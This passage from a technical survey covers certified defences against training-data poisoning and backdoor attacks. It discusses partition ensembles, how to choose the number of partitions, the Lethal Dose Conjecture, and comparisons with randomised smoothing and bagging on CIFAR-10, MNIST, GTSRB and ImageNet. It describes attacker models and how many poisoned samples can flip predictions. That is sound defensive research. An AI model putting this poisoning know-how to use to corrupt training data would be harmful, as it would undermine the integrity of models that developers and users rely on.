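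The low figure of 173 is probably due to the choice of λ. Regularisation that suits a model with 5,000 labels may be far too strong for one with 50. At λ = 0.01, the median radius on CIFAR-10 rose almost in proportion to the number of partitions, and the trend reversed between λ = 1 and λ = 5. A fairer comparison would choose the best λ separately for each number of partitions.

The accuracy of the pessimistic assumption therefore also depends on λ. With weak regularisation, a few flipped labels can change a model's vote even when its partition is large, so EnsembleCert improves little on vote counting. The same happens with any base model once the partitions are small enough. In all the experiments, the two certificates eventually converged as the number of partitions grew.

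### Whether partitioning is necessary

For some base models, the best number of partitions may be one. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026), a workshop poster, reports that on CIFAR-10 a single support vector machine trained on all the data was more robust than ensembles of 10, 100 or 1,000 models. The single model kept a non-trivial certified accuracy up to 1,000 label flips, or 2% of the training set, while SS-DPA with 1,000 partitions cannot certify anything beyond 500. When the task was to tell the digit 1 from the digit 7, a single kernel regression model still had a certified accuracy of almost 80% at an attack size where the best ensemble's was zero.

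Part of the reason is probably that these models already work by voting, and grouping the votes makes them easier to overturn. Suppose 1,000 labels of equal weight all support the correct one of two classes. In a single vote, an attacker has to flip 501 of them. If ten models each hold 100 of the labels, the attacker can win six models with 51 flips each, or 306 in total, and ignore the other four. With 1,000 models of one label each, the attacker again needs 501 flips.

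Ooi found a similar pattern with a different white-box method, on an artificial dataset of two interlocking half-moons. The method, from *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024), bounds how far poisoned data can push a network's weights during training. With 50,000 training points and up to 20 poisoned samples, a single network was certified on 93% of the test points, an ensemble of five on 87% and an ensemble of ten on 82%. The certified share began to rise again beyond 20 models, when the attacker could no longer reach every partition, but it took about 65 models to exceed the single network's share.

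The ensembles did worse largely because each network had less data, which loosened the bounds on its training. When Ooi gave every network 10,000 points regardless of the size of the ensemble, the certified share rose from 75% with one network to 87% with five and 89% with ten. Partitioning can therefore still help a robust base model if each copy has enough data.

These results show that a strong certificate against label flips does not always need heavy partitioning. SS-DPA's median of 392 flips on CIFAR-10 is well above 219, however, so the results do not establish that a few partitions give the best certificate.

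### Limits of the white-box certificates

EnsembleCert's published results cover only label flips. The kernel calculation depends on a fixed set of training images, so inserting or altering an image would invalidate it. The combining step would also work with the number of images an attacker must alter to change each base model's vote, but nobody has an efficient way to compute that number for networks of useful size. The results therefore don't justify replacing DPA's many partitions with ten for data from the open web.

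The results also depend heavily on the image features, and as in SS-DPA, the certificate holds only if the images are trustworthy. On CIFAR-10, the infinitely wide network that uses these features has one hidden layer and no non-linear activation, so it is in effect a linear classifier on fixed features. The MNIST model is slightly more complex, with one convolutional layer on top of the features. The results do not cover a deep network that learns its own features from labelled images.

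The equivalence with kernel methods is exact only for infinitely wide networks. For a real network whose narrowest layer has w units, the difference in output is, with high probability, at most proportional to ln w / √w. Widening the layer from 1,000 units to 100,000 reduces this bound only about sixfold. A certificate computed from the kernel is therefore not a strict guarantee for an ordinary network. A developer can avoid the problem by deploying the kernel model itself, for which the certificate is valid.

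EnsembleCert can also use certificates for networks of finite width. Mohgaonkar and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with small linear networks, using the same gradient-based bounds as Ooi. The certified accuracy was well above that of vote counting, but computing the bounds took so much work that the experiment covered only a few partitions.

Even with the kernel, certification is slow. On CIFAR-10 it averaged about 5 seconds per test image with 50 partitions and almost 2 minutes with 500. At 2 minutes each, the 10,000 test images would take about two weeks, whereas vote counting needs only one subtraction per image once the base models have voted. On MNIST the time ranged from 8 seconds to about 4 minutes. Kernel regression without partitions requires a matrix with an entry for every pair of training samples, or 2.5 billion entries for CIFAR-10. Mohgaonkar and colleagues therefore tested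 the single regression model only on the smaller task with two digits.

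## Choosing the number of partitions and the base model

The number of partitions, k, usually affects a partition ensemble's guarantees more than any other setting. A larger k reduces the share of the vote that one poisoned sample can affect, but it also leaves each base model with less data. If the winning class leads by a share m of the votes, DPA's certified radius is about km/2. Raising k therefore increases an input's radius only if m shrinks by a smaller factor than k grows. The radius cannot exceed k/2, however good the base models are. FA reuses samples but has the same trade-off, because each model still learns from 1/k of the data.

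### The trade-off on three datasets

Wang and colleagues ran DPA on CIFAR-10 with 50 and with 250 partitions.

| | k = 50 | k = 250 |
|---|---|---|
| Average images per model | 1,000 | 200 |
| Average accuracy of a base model | 56.15% | 35.21% |
| Clean accuracy of the ensemble | 70.15% | 55.84% |
| Certified accuracy at r = 10 | 46.44% | 44.31% |
| Certified accuracy at r = 20 | 19.36% | 34.01% |
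| Certified accuracy at r = 50 | 0% | 13.55% |
| Largest possible radius | 25 | 125 |

At r = 10, certifying a prediction requires a lead of 40% of the votes with 50 models but only 8% with 250. Of the images that each ensemble classifies correctly, 66% have the required lead with 50 models and 79% with 250. The larger ensemble's certified accuracy is still slightly lower, because it classifies fewer images correctly. At r = 20, the required leads are 80% and 16%, and the larger ensemble's certified accuracy is much higher.

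The k = 250 ensemble overtakes the k = 50 ensemble in certified accuracy somewhere between r = 11 and r = 15. At r = 15, certified accuracy is 33.46% with k = 50 and at least 34.01% with k = 250. The latter figure is the k = 250 result at r = 20, which is a lower bound because certified accuracy never rises as r increases.

For a target of r = 20, choosing a suitable k raises certified accuracy more than improving the vote does. In Ooi's experiments, 800 models with k = 50, run-off voting and averaging over seeds reached 27.43%. Plain DPA with k = 250 reaches 34.01% with fewer than a third as many models, but its clean accuracy is about 14 points lower, a loss that applies even when there is no attack.

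Levine and Feizi also tried k = 1,000, which leaves about 50 images per model. Clean accuracy fell to 44.52%. Certified accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, so this ensemble is worse than the one with k = 50 at every attack size up to 10. It is useful only against very large attacks, because its certification limit is r = 500, while the ensemble with k = 250 cannot certify anything beyond r = 125. Training on one graphics card took about 1.2 hours in total for 50 models, 2.4 hours for 250 and 5 hours for 1,000.

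MNIST can be split much more finely with little loss of ensemble accuracy. Going from 1,200 partitions to 3,000 cut the average base model's accuracy from 76.97% to 49.54%, but the ensemble's clean accuracy fell only from 95.85% to 93.36%. The median certified radius rose from 448 to 509, a gain of 14% for two and a half times as many models, so weaker votes offset most of the benefit of the larger k. The gain is more noticeable at a fixed attack size of r = 500, where certified accuracy is about 32% with k = 1,200 and at least 50% with k = 3,000.

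On GTSRB, doubling k from 50 to 100 lowered certified accuracy at almost every attack size. Clean accuracy fell from 89.20% to 55.90% and the median radius from 20 to 4. At r = 20, Wang and colleagues report certified accuracy of 22.84% with k = 100, while Ooi obtained 51.16% with k = 50. The larger ensemble does better only near r = 24, close to the largest radius that k = 50 can certify. GTSRB has 43 classes, so with k = 100 each base model has about nine training images per class.

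### From a target attack size to a value of k

A developer should start from the attack, for example by estimating how many samples one outsider could insert before anyone noticed. Given that target r, the choice of k can proceed as follows:

1. Rule out every k below 2r, because no input could have a large enough radius.
2. Start with k at about 4r, which requires the winning class to lead by half the votes.
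3. Try a few values on either side, and estimate clean accuracy and certified accuracy at r for each.
4. Among the values with acceptable clean accuracy, take the one with the highest certified accuracy at r.

The factor of 4 is only a starting point. On CIFAR-10, k = 50 stopped being the better choice when k was between 3.3 and 4.5 times r, but on GTSRB it was still far ahead at 2.5 times r. Easy tasks allow a smaller factor because the base models agree more often, so many inputs have radii close to the maximum. The lower limit of 2r applies to certificates that count votes. When base models provably resist label flips, the white-box certificates of Mohgaonkar and colleagues can work with far fewer partitions.

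The developer must not choose the number of partitions, k, or the base model by experimenting on the untrusted training set. If one poisoned sample could change k, it could move every other sample to a new partition, and the proof would fail. A small trusted dataset is enough for the experiments, because each base model needs only N/k samples, where N is the size of the full training set. For CIFAR-10 with k = 250, ten trial models need 2,000 trusted images, plus some for testing. Agreement among the ten models gives a rough estimate of the vote margins.

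One can also choose k by measuring how well the ensemble withstands a particular attack. *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks* (2026) describes a sweep over k with 20% of the training data poisoned. The experimenters chose 15 partitions, which kept accuracy above 80%. Targeted misclassification stayed below 1% when at most 15% of the data was poisoned, but reached 28% when 40% was. A vote among 15 models can certify robustness to at most seven poisoned samples, so the guarantee covers almost none of this resistance, and a better attack might overcome it.

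### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

A better base model needs less data, so the developer can raise k without losing accuracy. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* uses this observation to propose a limit on every defence. For a given test input, let n be the smallest number of clean training samples from which some learner predicts the input's most likely label with at least a fixed probability, such as 90%. The conjecture is that, for any learner and any training set of size N, an attacker can reduce the chance of a correct prediction to that of a random guess by altering, on average, on the order of N/n samples.

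"Of order" means up to an unspecified constant factor. The attacker knows the distribution of the clean data and may insert and remove samples. The value of n depends on the input, so an easily recognised digit 1 can have a much higher limit than an ambiguous 8.

Intuitively, a learner needs about n clean samples. If the attacker has poisoned several times N/n of the N samples, a random selection of n will usually contain some poison, and the learner has no reliable way to find n clean ones.

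The argument that DPA would then come within a constant factor of the limit has four steps:

1. Take the most data-efficient learner. Suppose that with n clean samples, its probability of giving the right answer exceeds that of any particular wrong answer by Δ.
2. Set k = N/n, so that each partition holds about n samples.
3. If the hash spreads the data evenly, each partition resembles a fresh sample of size n. The vote shares then approximate the learner's probabilities, and the winning class leads by a share of about Δ.
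4. The certified radius is about kΔ/2, which equals (Δ/2) × (N/n).

Since Δ is fixed, the radius grows in proportion to N/n, which is the fastest rate possible under the conjecture. Suppose a learner needs 1,000 images to reach a lead of 0.4 on some CIFAR-10 input. With 50,000 training images, k is 50 and the radius is about 10. A learner that needs only 500 images for the same lead allows k = 100 and a radius of about 20. The same argument applies to FA.

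### Where the limit has been proved, and where it fails

The conjecture paper works through two simple tasks in full. In the first, the inputs fall into perfectly separated groups, and the learner only has to discover each group's label. With q equally common groups, the learner needs on the order of q samples to see one from the test input's group. Only about N/q of the N training samples come from that group, so an attacker who alters that many can hide its label. In the second task, every input has its own unrelated label, so the learner can only memorise. With M possible inputs, the same reasoning shows that the learner needs on the order of M samples and an attacker needs to alter on the order of N/M.

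Both proofs apply only to learners whose predictions swap when two labels are swapped throughout the relevant training data. This excludes a program that always answers "dog", which classifies every dog correctly and cannot be affected by poisoning. It also excludes a pretrained model that can already recognise dogs and match them to the label "dog". Such a model might need no training samples for the task, which would leave N/n undefined.

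The third case in the paper is less conclusive. Each class forms a bell-shaped cloud of points around its own centre, and the right answer is the class with the nearest centre. The paper measures how far apart two distributions are by their total variation distance δ, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. An attacker can make data from one distribution look exactly like data from the other by altering about δN samples, and a learner needs at least on the order of 1/δ samples to tell them apart. These two facts match the conjecture only if 1/δ samples are also enough. Two bell curves that nearly coincide take about 1/δ² samples to tell apart, so n is much larger than the proof's lower bound of 1/δ, and N/n is smaller than the δN samples altered in the proof's attack.

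Noisy labels can produce this gap. Suppose all the training samples are copies of one input and each label is correct with probability 51%. A learner that treats the two labels alike needs about 6,800 samples to identify the right one with 95% probability. For a training set of a million, N/n is about 150. But the correct label leads by about 510,000 to 490,000, so a majority vote over the whole set withstands nearly 10,000 label flips. If the labels are correct only 50.1% of the time and there are 100 million of them, N/n is still about 150, but the majority vote withstands nearly 100,000 flips. No constant multiple of N/n bounds the number of flips withstood in all such cases, so the conjecture cannot hold for every task with noisy labels.

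The same example shows that k = N/n is not always the best choice. About 150 models with 6,800 labels each would give a radius of roughly 66, whereas a million models with one label each would match the majority vote. Weak models trained on little data can be better than reliable ones trained on more if the lead falls more slowly than the amount of data per model.

Learning theory gives stronger support for tasks without label noise. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker who knows the test input and can replace a fraction η of the training samples. The paper assumes that some classifier in a known family makes no mistakes. The family's complexity is its VC dimension v, the largest number of points that its members can label in every possible way. The paper proves that the lowest error any learner can guarantee is of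 order vη. To guarantee an error below a fixed level, a learner can therefore tolerate only on the order of N/v replaced samples. Since on the order of v clean samples are enough for moderate accuracy, this limit has the same form as N/n.

The method that reaches the limit closely resembles DPA. It cuts the training set into about 7ηN blocks, trains a model on each and takes a majority vote. The blocks can follow the order of the file because this attacker can only replace samples, which leaves the others in place. The result concerns the hardest distribution for a family of classifiers and the average error over inputs, so it does not prove the conjecture for each input of each task. The constants in the upper and lower bounds are also far apart.

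Deterministic methods face a different limit when even the best classifier in the family makes mistakes. Hanneke and colleagues proved that an attacker can then force any deterministic learner to make about twice as many errors as that classifier. Suppose the labels for some input are split almost evenly. As the balance shifts from one label to the other, a deterministic rule has to switch its answer at some point. When the data lie close to that point, an attacker who knows the test example's true label can push them to the wrong side by changing on the order of √N samples. The learner is then wrong nearly every time, while random guessing would be wrong half the time.

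Randomising the learner avoids this. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) proved in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* that a randomised learner can keep the extra error to order √(vη), up to logarithmic factors, and that no learner can do better. The bound holds even if the attacker sees the random bits before poisoning the data. However, it limits the average error and does not certify individual predictions. DPA's certificates remain valid in these cases, but an input whose votes are almost evenly split has a certified radius near zero.

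*What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* criticises the conjecture as hard to apply in practice, because n is usually unknown and hard to estimate, and an unspecified constant can make a big difference to a developer. The paper also argues that the limit is too pessimistic when the attacker can only insert samples and wants to lower accuracy on the whole test set. Its evidence is that DPA with k = 500 certifies 0% of CIFAR-10 images against 250 poisoned samples (0.5% of the data), whereas the best known attack of this kind needed 3% poisoned data to cut an undefended model's accuracy from 95% to 81%.

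The objections about n and the constant are sound, but the 0% figure is weak evidence against the conjecture. With 500 models, 250 is the largest radius any input could have, so certified accuracy at that radius would be close to zero for almost any task. The paper's MNIST example, 600 poisoned samples against FA with k = 1,200, is also exactly at the k/2 limit. Both comparisons are between a guaranteed minimum and the best attack found so far, and the true value could be anywhere between the two.

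### Base models that learn from less data

The conjecture's practical advice is easy to test, whether or not the conjecture is true. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* describes an experiment that kept Levine and Feizi's network design but trained it with AutoAugment, which adds variety to the training images by distorting them in preset ways. The new base models reached the same accuracy as before with half as much data on CIFAR-10 and between a quarter and a third as much on GTSRB.

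The experimenters then raised k until the base models were only as accurate as the old ones. At similar certified accuracy, the tolerated attack size roughly doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on GTSRB. The CIFAR-10 gain did not depend on tuning the distortions to the dataset, since a recipe designed for ImageNet gave about the same gain as one designed for CIFAR-10.

The paper credits the gains to augmentation alone, but the experiment also changed the training schedule. The old schedule used batches of 128 images and 200 passes over the data. The new one used batches of 16, a lower learning rate, and 600 passes on CIFAR-10 or 1,000 on GTSRB. For a model with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, this raises the number of weight updates from about 1,600 to about 37,500. Some of the improvement probably comes from giving models trained on small partitions enough updates. Too few updates could also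 explain part of the collapse on GTSRB at k = 100, where the old schedule makes only three or four per pass. A developer should therefore adjust the schedule to the partition size before concluding that k is too large. The extra passes require about three times as much computation on CIFAR-10 and five times as much on GTSRB.

The conjecture is also a reason to look for a better learner whenever another defence beats DPA. On CIFAR-10, an earlier defence based on nearest neighbours tolerated many more poisoned samples than DPA when the required clean accuracy was low. It compared images by hand-designed features that describe the directions of edges. A fixed formula computes these features, so poisoned training data cannot corrupt them. DPA became about as robust as the earlier defence when its base models used the same features and classified each image by a vote among nearby images. The earlier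 defence's advantage had come from the features, which suited very small amounts of data.

Gosch and colleagues report a large gain of the same kind for graph networks, which classify connected items such as research papers that cite each other. On the citation dataset Cora-ML, splitting the labels among 100 partitions reduced clean accuracy to just over 20%. Methods that fill in missing labels and links restored it to 70–80%.

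Learned features can almost eliminate the loss of accuracy from a large k. Going from 50 partitions to 1,000 on CIFAR-10 lowered clean accuracy by less than 2 points with the shared features of SS-DPA, compared with almost 26 points for plain DPA. On GTSRB with k = 100, the average base model was 94.96% accurate with shared features and 35.64% accurate without them.

However, SS-DPA protects only against label flips. To protect against inserted images, a developer could instead freeze a feature network pretrained on other data and train only a small classifier on each partition. If the choice of network does not depend on the untrusted training set, inserting a sample still changes only one vote, and DPA's certificate applies.

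That certificate covers only the data that the developer partitions. Every base model uses the same pretrained network, so one poisoned pretraining image could in principle change all the votes, and the certified radius for pretraining data is therefore zero. This matters most when both datasets come from the web, since an attacker who posts a poisoned image may get it into both. The developer then needs a separate reason to trust the pretrained network, such as a controlled source for its training data.

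### A thousand classes on ImageNet

In the largest of these image experiments, Wang and Feizi tested narrower base models on ImageNet images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. The dataset has 1,000 classes and about 1,280 training images per class. Computation in most layers grows with the square of the width, so k models with their width divided by √k should together need about as much computation per image as one model of the original width.

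The next table gives their results. Top-1 accuracy is ordinary clean accuracy. For top-100 accuracy, a prediction is correct if the true class is among the 100 highest-ranked classes. Wang and Feizi use this measure as a stand-in for an easier task. Prediction times are for 50,000 images.

| k | Training (hours) | Prediction (seconds) | Top-1, ensemble | Top-1, one base model | Top-100, ensemble | Top-100, one base model |
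|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 | 13.6 | 52.53% | – | 97.03% | – |
| 3 | 3.7 | 26.6 | 35.92% | 32.88% | 92.70% | 90.92% |
| 4 | 3.3 | 29.9 | 32.06% | 24.02% | 91.95% | 85.71% |
| 7 | 3.0 | 44.7 | 25.96% | 18.56% | 88.72% | 81.20% |
| 9 | 2.9 | 56.0 | 23.57% | 15.40% | 86.85% | 77.33% |
| 16 | 2.9 | 77.9 | 18.29% | 10.93% | 83.17% | 72.27% |

Training takes less compute as k grows, because each training image goes through only one narrow network, but prediction gets slower, because every test image goes through all k of them. Making the networks narrower only partly offsets this slowdown. The computation in the first layer and in the final layer, which scores 1,000 classes, falls only in proportion to the width, so these layers take up a larger share of the time as the networks shrink.

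Almost all of the lost accuracy comes from the smaller training sets rather than the narrower networks. With k = 4, each base model is half as wide as the original. A network of that width reached 50.72% when trained on all the data, less than two points below the original, but only 24.02% when trained on a quarter of it. Part of that drop may again be due to short training, since 20 passes over a quarter of the images give only a quarter as many updates.

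Wang and Feizi propose the data-to-complexity ratio as a guide to how large k can be while accuracy stays acceptable. The ratio is the size of the training set divided by the number of samples one model needs to come close to the target accuracy. A developer can estimate it by training single models on smaller and smaller shares of the data, which takes much less computation than training whole ensembles. With k = 16, training one base model took about 0.2 hours. For a target of 90% top-100 accuracy, the estimate from single models is k = 3, where one model reaches 90.92%, but the full ensemble also meets the target at k = 4.

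The ratio gives a conservative k, sometimes far lower than necessary, because it doesn't account for the benefit of voting. On MNIST with 3,000 partitions, the average base model was right only half the time, yet the ensemble was right 93% of the time. The ratio is most accurate when the target is high and the base models already come close to it. When the base models are weaker but make different mistakes, the developer can use a larger k than the ratio gives.

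The ImageNet ensembles still offer very little certified protection. With 16 models, top-1 accuracy has already fallen by 34 points, and no prediction can have a certified radius above 8 in a training set of 1.28 million images. Certifying even one prediction against 250 inserted images would take at least 500 models, each trained on about two or three images per class.

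## Comparison with randomised smoothing and bagging

Partition ensembles split the training set into fixed, separate groups, which leaves each model short of data. Other certified defences also take a vote, but they train each of many models on a randomly altered version of the training set and predict the class that wins most often. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2026) shows that DPA can be described in the same way. Its random step is to pick one of the k partitions, and the probability that the resulting model predicts a class equals that class's share of DPA's votes.

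Because this step has only k possible outcomes, the developer can train all k models and count the votes exactly. Randomised smoothing and bagging have far too many possible outcomes for that. Random label flips can turn a two-class set of 13,007 images into 2^13,007 different versions, and there are 50,000^1,000 ways to draw 1,000 images with replacement from 50,000. With these methods, the developer must either bound the vote by calculation or estimate it, with some risk of error, from a sample of models.

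### Random labels

Rosenfeld and colleagues flip each training label independently with a probability q below one half. An attacker who has already flipped a few labels only slightly changes the odds of each random version, so a large enough majority survives. With two classes, a winner with a share p of the vote is safe against r label flips if

r ≤ −ln(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) ln((1 − q)/q)).

For p = 0.99, this gives a radius of 4 flips with q = 0.3 and 19 flips with q = 0.4. More label noise gives a larger radius if the majority stays the same, but it also produces worse models, which tends to shrink the majority.

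Certifying a large radius requires a majority too lopsided to confirm by sampling. With q = 0.4, certifying 100 flips requires the losing class to receive at most about 2 votes in 100 million. If a developer trained 10,000 models and all of them agreed, the developer could conclude only that p is at least 99.93%, with a 0.1% risk of error, and the formula would then certify 36 flips.

Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid sampling by using linear least-squares classifiers, whose output is a weighted sum of the training labels. The Chernoff bound, a standard inequality, limits the probability that random flips reverse the sign of this sum. The certificate is therefore deterministic, but it uses a bound rather than an exact vote count. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, describe the bound as loose. They can obtain a tight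 certificate for the same noise only by estimating the vote with an ensemble.

The calculation takes little more computation than ordinary classification. On Dogfish, a task of telling dogs from fish in ImageNet photographs, Rosenfeld and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 81.3% against an attacker who could reduce an undefended classifier's accuracy to below 1%. On the task of telling the digits 1 and 7 apart, clean accuracy was 99.1% without the defence and 4.6 points lower with it.

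They also present the method as a certified defence against clean-label attacks, arguing that altering an image so that it no longer fits its label is equivalent to altering the label. The theorem does not establish this, because it compares two sets of labels for the same images, and altering one image can change the weight of every label in the sum.

### Random pixel values

RAB, a defence by Weber and colleagues, adds Gaussian noise to every pixel of every training image and of the test image. Its certificate holds as long as the total change to the training images stays within a bound. This change is measured by the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes across the dataset. Changing a single pixel from black to white gives a norm of 1.

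Levine and Feizi report that the 2020 version of RAB certified perturbations with a total L2 length of at most 2 across the 13,007 images of the digits 1 and 7. Turning four black pixels white would reach this limit, so the certificate would not normally cover even one replaced image. The 2020 version also assumes that all the labels are correct.

However, the attacker may spread the same budget over the whole dataset. A length of 2 covers an attack that changes one pixel in each of the 13,007 images by 4 of its 255 brightness levels. Someone who controls the camera or the compression software could make such a change. DPA counts it as 13,007 replacements, an attack of size 26,014, and no partition ensemble trained on 13,007 images could certify a prediction against that. Smoothing therefore has its clearest advantage over partition ensembles when an attack makes small changes to very many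 samples.

With neural networks, RAB has to estimate the vote, so any finite number of models leaves some probability of an invalid certificate, though this approaches zero as models are added. Each model also trains on a noisy copy of the whole dataset, so a thousand models take a thousand full training runs, whereas the models in a DPA ensemble together process each training image only once per pass.

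### Random selection of samples

Bagging was in use long before it was applied to poisoning. Statisticians train models on random subsets so that the combined prediction depends less on particular samples, and one recommendation for a close variant is to give each model half of the data. A poisoned sample would then reach half of the models, so a useful certificate needs much smaller subsets. At about the same time as Levine and Feizi developed DPA, Jia and colleagues worked out such a certificate. They draw a separate "bag" of samples for each model, with replacement. Chen and colleagues' randomised selection also includes binomial selection, which puts each sample into a subset independently with a fixed probability.

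These certificates share DPA's assumption that one poisoned sample gives the attacker control of any model that trains on it. If the attacker replaces m of N samples and each bag holds s samples, the share of possible bags that contain at least one poisoned sample is

1 − (1 − m/N)^s.

The winning class is safe if its lead exceeds twice the share of bags that contain a poisoned sample. With 50,000 images, bags of 1,000 and ten replaced images, that share is 18.1%, so the required lead is 36.3%. Rose and Oprea show that this condition gives the best possible certificate from vote shares alone. The reason is that a bag either contains a poisoned sample or is exactly what it would have been without the attack.

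The error probability arises because the lead is estimated. The developer trains perhaps 1,000 models, counts their votes and calculates how far the true vote shares could plausibly be from the observed ones. With bags of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, these models take about 20 times as much training as DPA with k = 50.

If each input carries a 0.1% risk of error, a service that certifies a million inputs could issue as many as 1,000 invalid certificates on average. The developer can divide a fixed total risk among the inputs, but must decide in advance how many there will be. Wang and colleagues point out that an online service may have no limit on the number of inputs. DPA has no risk of sampling error, however many inputs it certifies.

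### Disjoint groups or random subsets

In Levine and Feizi's example, an attacker flips 200 labels among 60,000 samples, and each model uses 50 labels. A flipped label appears in 15.4% of random subsets and at most 16.7% of the 1,200 disjoint groups. The winning class therefore needs a lead of 33.3% of the vote with disjoint groups, compared with 30.8% with random subsets if the developer could evaluate every one.

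In practice, having to estimate the vote shares more than cancels this advantage. With two classes and 1,200 disjoint groups, the winner needs 800 votes, or 801 if it loses ties. With 1,200 models trained on random subsets, it needs about 836. About 785 votes would be enough if the sample matched the true shares exactly, which is a lead 2.5 percentage points smaller than disjoint groups require. The other 51 votes limit the risk of error from a lucky draw to 0.1%. The developer would have to train about 13,000 models on random subsets, rather than 1,200, to bring the required vote share down to the level for disjoint groups.

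Disjoint groups compare this well with random subsets only when the attack is small relative to the number of groups. With 1,200 disjoint groups, 600 flips can affect half of the models, whereas only 39.5% of random subsets would contain a flipped label. 600 flips is therefore the limit for disjoint groups, even if every model agrees. Random subsets could still certify a nearly unanimous vote against about 820 flips, because several flipped labels often land in the same subset, while in the worst case for disjoint groups every flip lands in a different group. Hash bagging, a later variant, removes the sampling error from bagging by choosing the bags with a hash.

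### Infinite Aggregation

Finite Aggregation connects the two approaches. With random hash functions, as the spreading degree d grows without limit, every training sample reaches exactly 1/k of the models, independently of the other samples. Wang and colleagues call this limit Infinite Aggregation. It predicts the class that a model is most likely to output when trained on a random subset that includes each sample independently with probability 1/k. This is the same classifier as Chen and colleagues' binomial selection, but with a different certificate.

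Let m be the predicted class's lead over a rival, as a share of all possible subsets. Let m_t be its lead among the subsets that include training sample t. Removing t reduces m by at most (1 + m_t)/k, and inserting a new sample reduces it by at most (1 + m)/k. The prediction is safe against an attack of size r if the r largest of these reductions add up to no more than m, or to less than m if the rival would win a tie.

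An inserted sample joins a random selection of subsets, and the votes of the models trained on them are typical of the whole ensemble. If the attacker can only insert samples, the condition therefore simplifies to r ≤ km/(1 + m), which is the upper limit on FA's radius. Removals can do more damage because the attacker can choose samples that helped many models vote for the winner, in which case m_t exceeds m.

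Computing this certificate exactly is infeasible because a training set of N samples has 2^N subsets. FA instead uses kd subsets and computes an exact certificate for the vote among them. The certificates of Jia et al. and Chen et al. use only the overall lead, and so do not use the information in m_t. Wang et al. suggest that this may partly explain why partition ensembles usually outperform randomised selection. It may explain an advantage for FA, but DPA's certificate also uses only the lead.

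### Whose poisoned samples count as one

Wang and colleagues report that, on CIFAR-10, DPA certifies more than 46% of test images against 10 poisoned samples and about 34% against 20. The sampled methods certify below 40% and 25%, with an error rate of 0.1%. DPA's two figures come from different ensembles, with k = 50 and k = 250, and a developer has to choose one. However, DPA still does better with k = 250 alone, which gives 44.31% and 34.01%.

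The comparison applies to inserted samples, which every method counts as one each. A replaced image also counts as one poisoned sample in bagging, because it takes the original's place in the same bags, but it counts as two in DPA. DPA therefore needs a radius of 20 to cover 10 arbitrary replacements and a radius of 40 to cover 20. With k = 250, its certified accuracy at these radii is 34.01% and 18.99%. Both figures are below the upper limits of 40% and 25% for the sampled methods, so either approach could have the higher certified accuracy.

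If the attacker can replace samples but not insert or remove them, the developer can assign samples to partitions by their position in the file. Each replacement then changes only one partition, so DPA should regain roughly its original figures. This assignment is unsafe if the attacker can also insert samples, as on the open web.

### Combining bagging with noise

Plain bagging concedes every bag that contains a poisoned image, even if the attacker changed only one pixel slightly. Rose and Oprea draw a bag and then add noise to the images in it. The noise makes it hard to tell a slightly altered image from the original, so the attacker gains only some of the affected bags. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ and one altered image in the bag, the share that the attacker can gain is at most

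2Φ(ε/(2σ)) − 1,

where ε is the length of the change to the image and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the bag contains j altered images, ε√j replaces ε.

With σ = 0.5, which Rose and Oprea used on MNIST, a change of length 0.5 lets the attacker control at most 38% of the bags that contain one altered image. The limit rises to 68% for a change of length 1 and 95% for a change of length 2. Length 1 corresponds to about nine brightness levels on each of an image's 784 pixels. The experiments match this calculation, since the certified radius was substantially larger than with plain bagging at length 1 but nearly the same at length 2. Noise is therefore useful only if the developer has good reason to believe that the attacker's changes are small.

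The combination also does much better than RAB. Rose and Oprea tested both methods on the digits 1 and 7 against an attacker who could change some training images by length 1 and add a trigger of the same length to the test image. RAB had no useful certified accuracy once the attacker altered more than 0.5% of the training images. The combination certified more than 45% of test images when 2% of the training images, or about 260, were altered. The total length of 260 such changes is about 16, and hiding that much would take enough noise to make the digits unrecognisable. A bag of 100 images would contain only about two altered images, with a total change of length about 1.4.

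These certificates cover replacements but not insertions or removals. They also need ensembles of 10,000 models on MNIST and 1,000 on CIFAR-10, and have an error probability of 0.1%.

BagFlip, an earlier method by Zhang and colleagues, combines bagging with random changes to pixel values and labels. Its certificates assume a limit on how many pixels the attacker can change in each image, but not on how much each pixel can change. Because BagFlip draws random pixel values and labels from sets of the same size, it cannot certify label changes for black-and-white images in ten classes. Rose and Oprea reproduce its certificates exactly with much less computation. For bags of 100 784-pixel images and a limit of ten changed pixels, the number of steps falls from on the order of 6.6 billion to about a million, ignoring constant factors.

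Label noise is harder to use than image noise, because an image with many noisy pixels can still be recognisable, but a wrong label gives the model no correct information about the class. In Rose and Oprea's experiments, label noise improved on plain bagging only for tasks with two classes. On the digits 1 and 7, strong noise on both images and labels extended the certificates to attacks on 3.5% of the training set.

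Part of the gain in these methods comes from tighter bounds. The simplest way to compare clean and attacked data is the total variation distance, the largest possible difference in the probability of any event. Suppose a class has 85% of the vote, and a change of length 0.5 with σ = 0.5 gives a total variation distance of 38%. Subtracting this distance from the class's vote leaves 47%, which is too little for a majority.

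But an attack that gains 38% on some events cannot gain that much on every event. For Gaussian noise, the exact worst case leaves the class with 51%, so the prediction is safe. Rose and Oprea obtain results like this from hockey-stick divergences, which measure the largest value of P(A) − βQ(A) over all events A, where P and Q are the probabilities under attacked and clean data. Each value of β gives a different divergence, and using a range of values describes the attack more fully than the total variation distance alone, which is the case β = 1.

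### When a partition ensemble covers a backdoor

DPA's theorem holds for one fixed test input, and that input may contain a backdoor trigger. If the attack on the training data is no larger than the input's certified radius, a partition ensemble makes the same prediction for it as it would have made after training on clean data.

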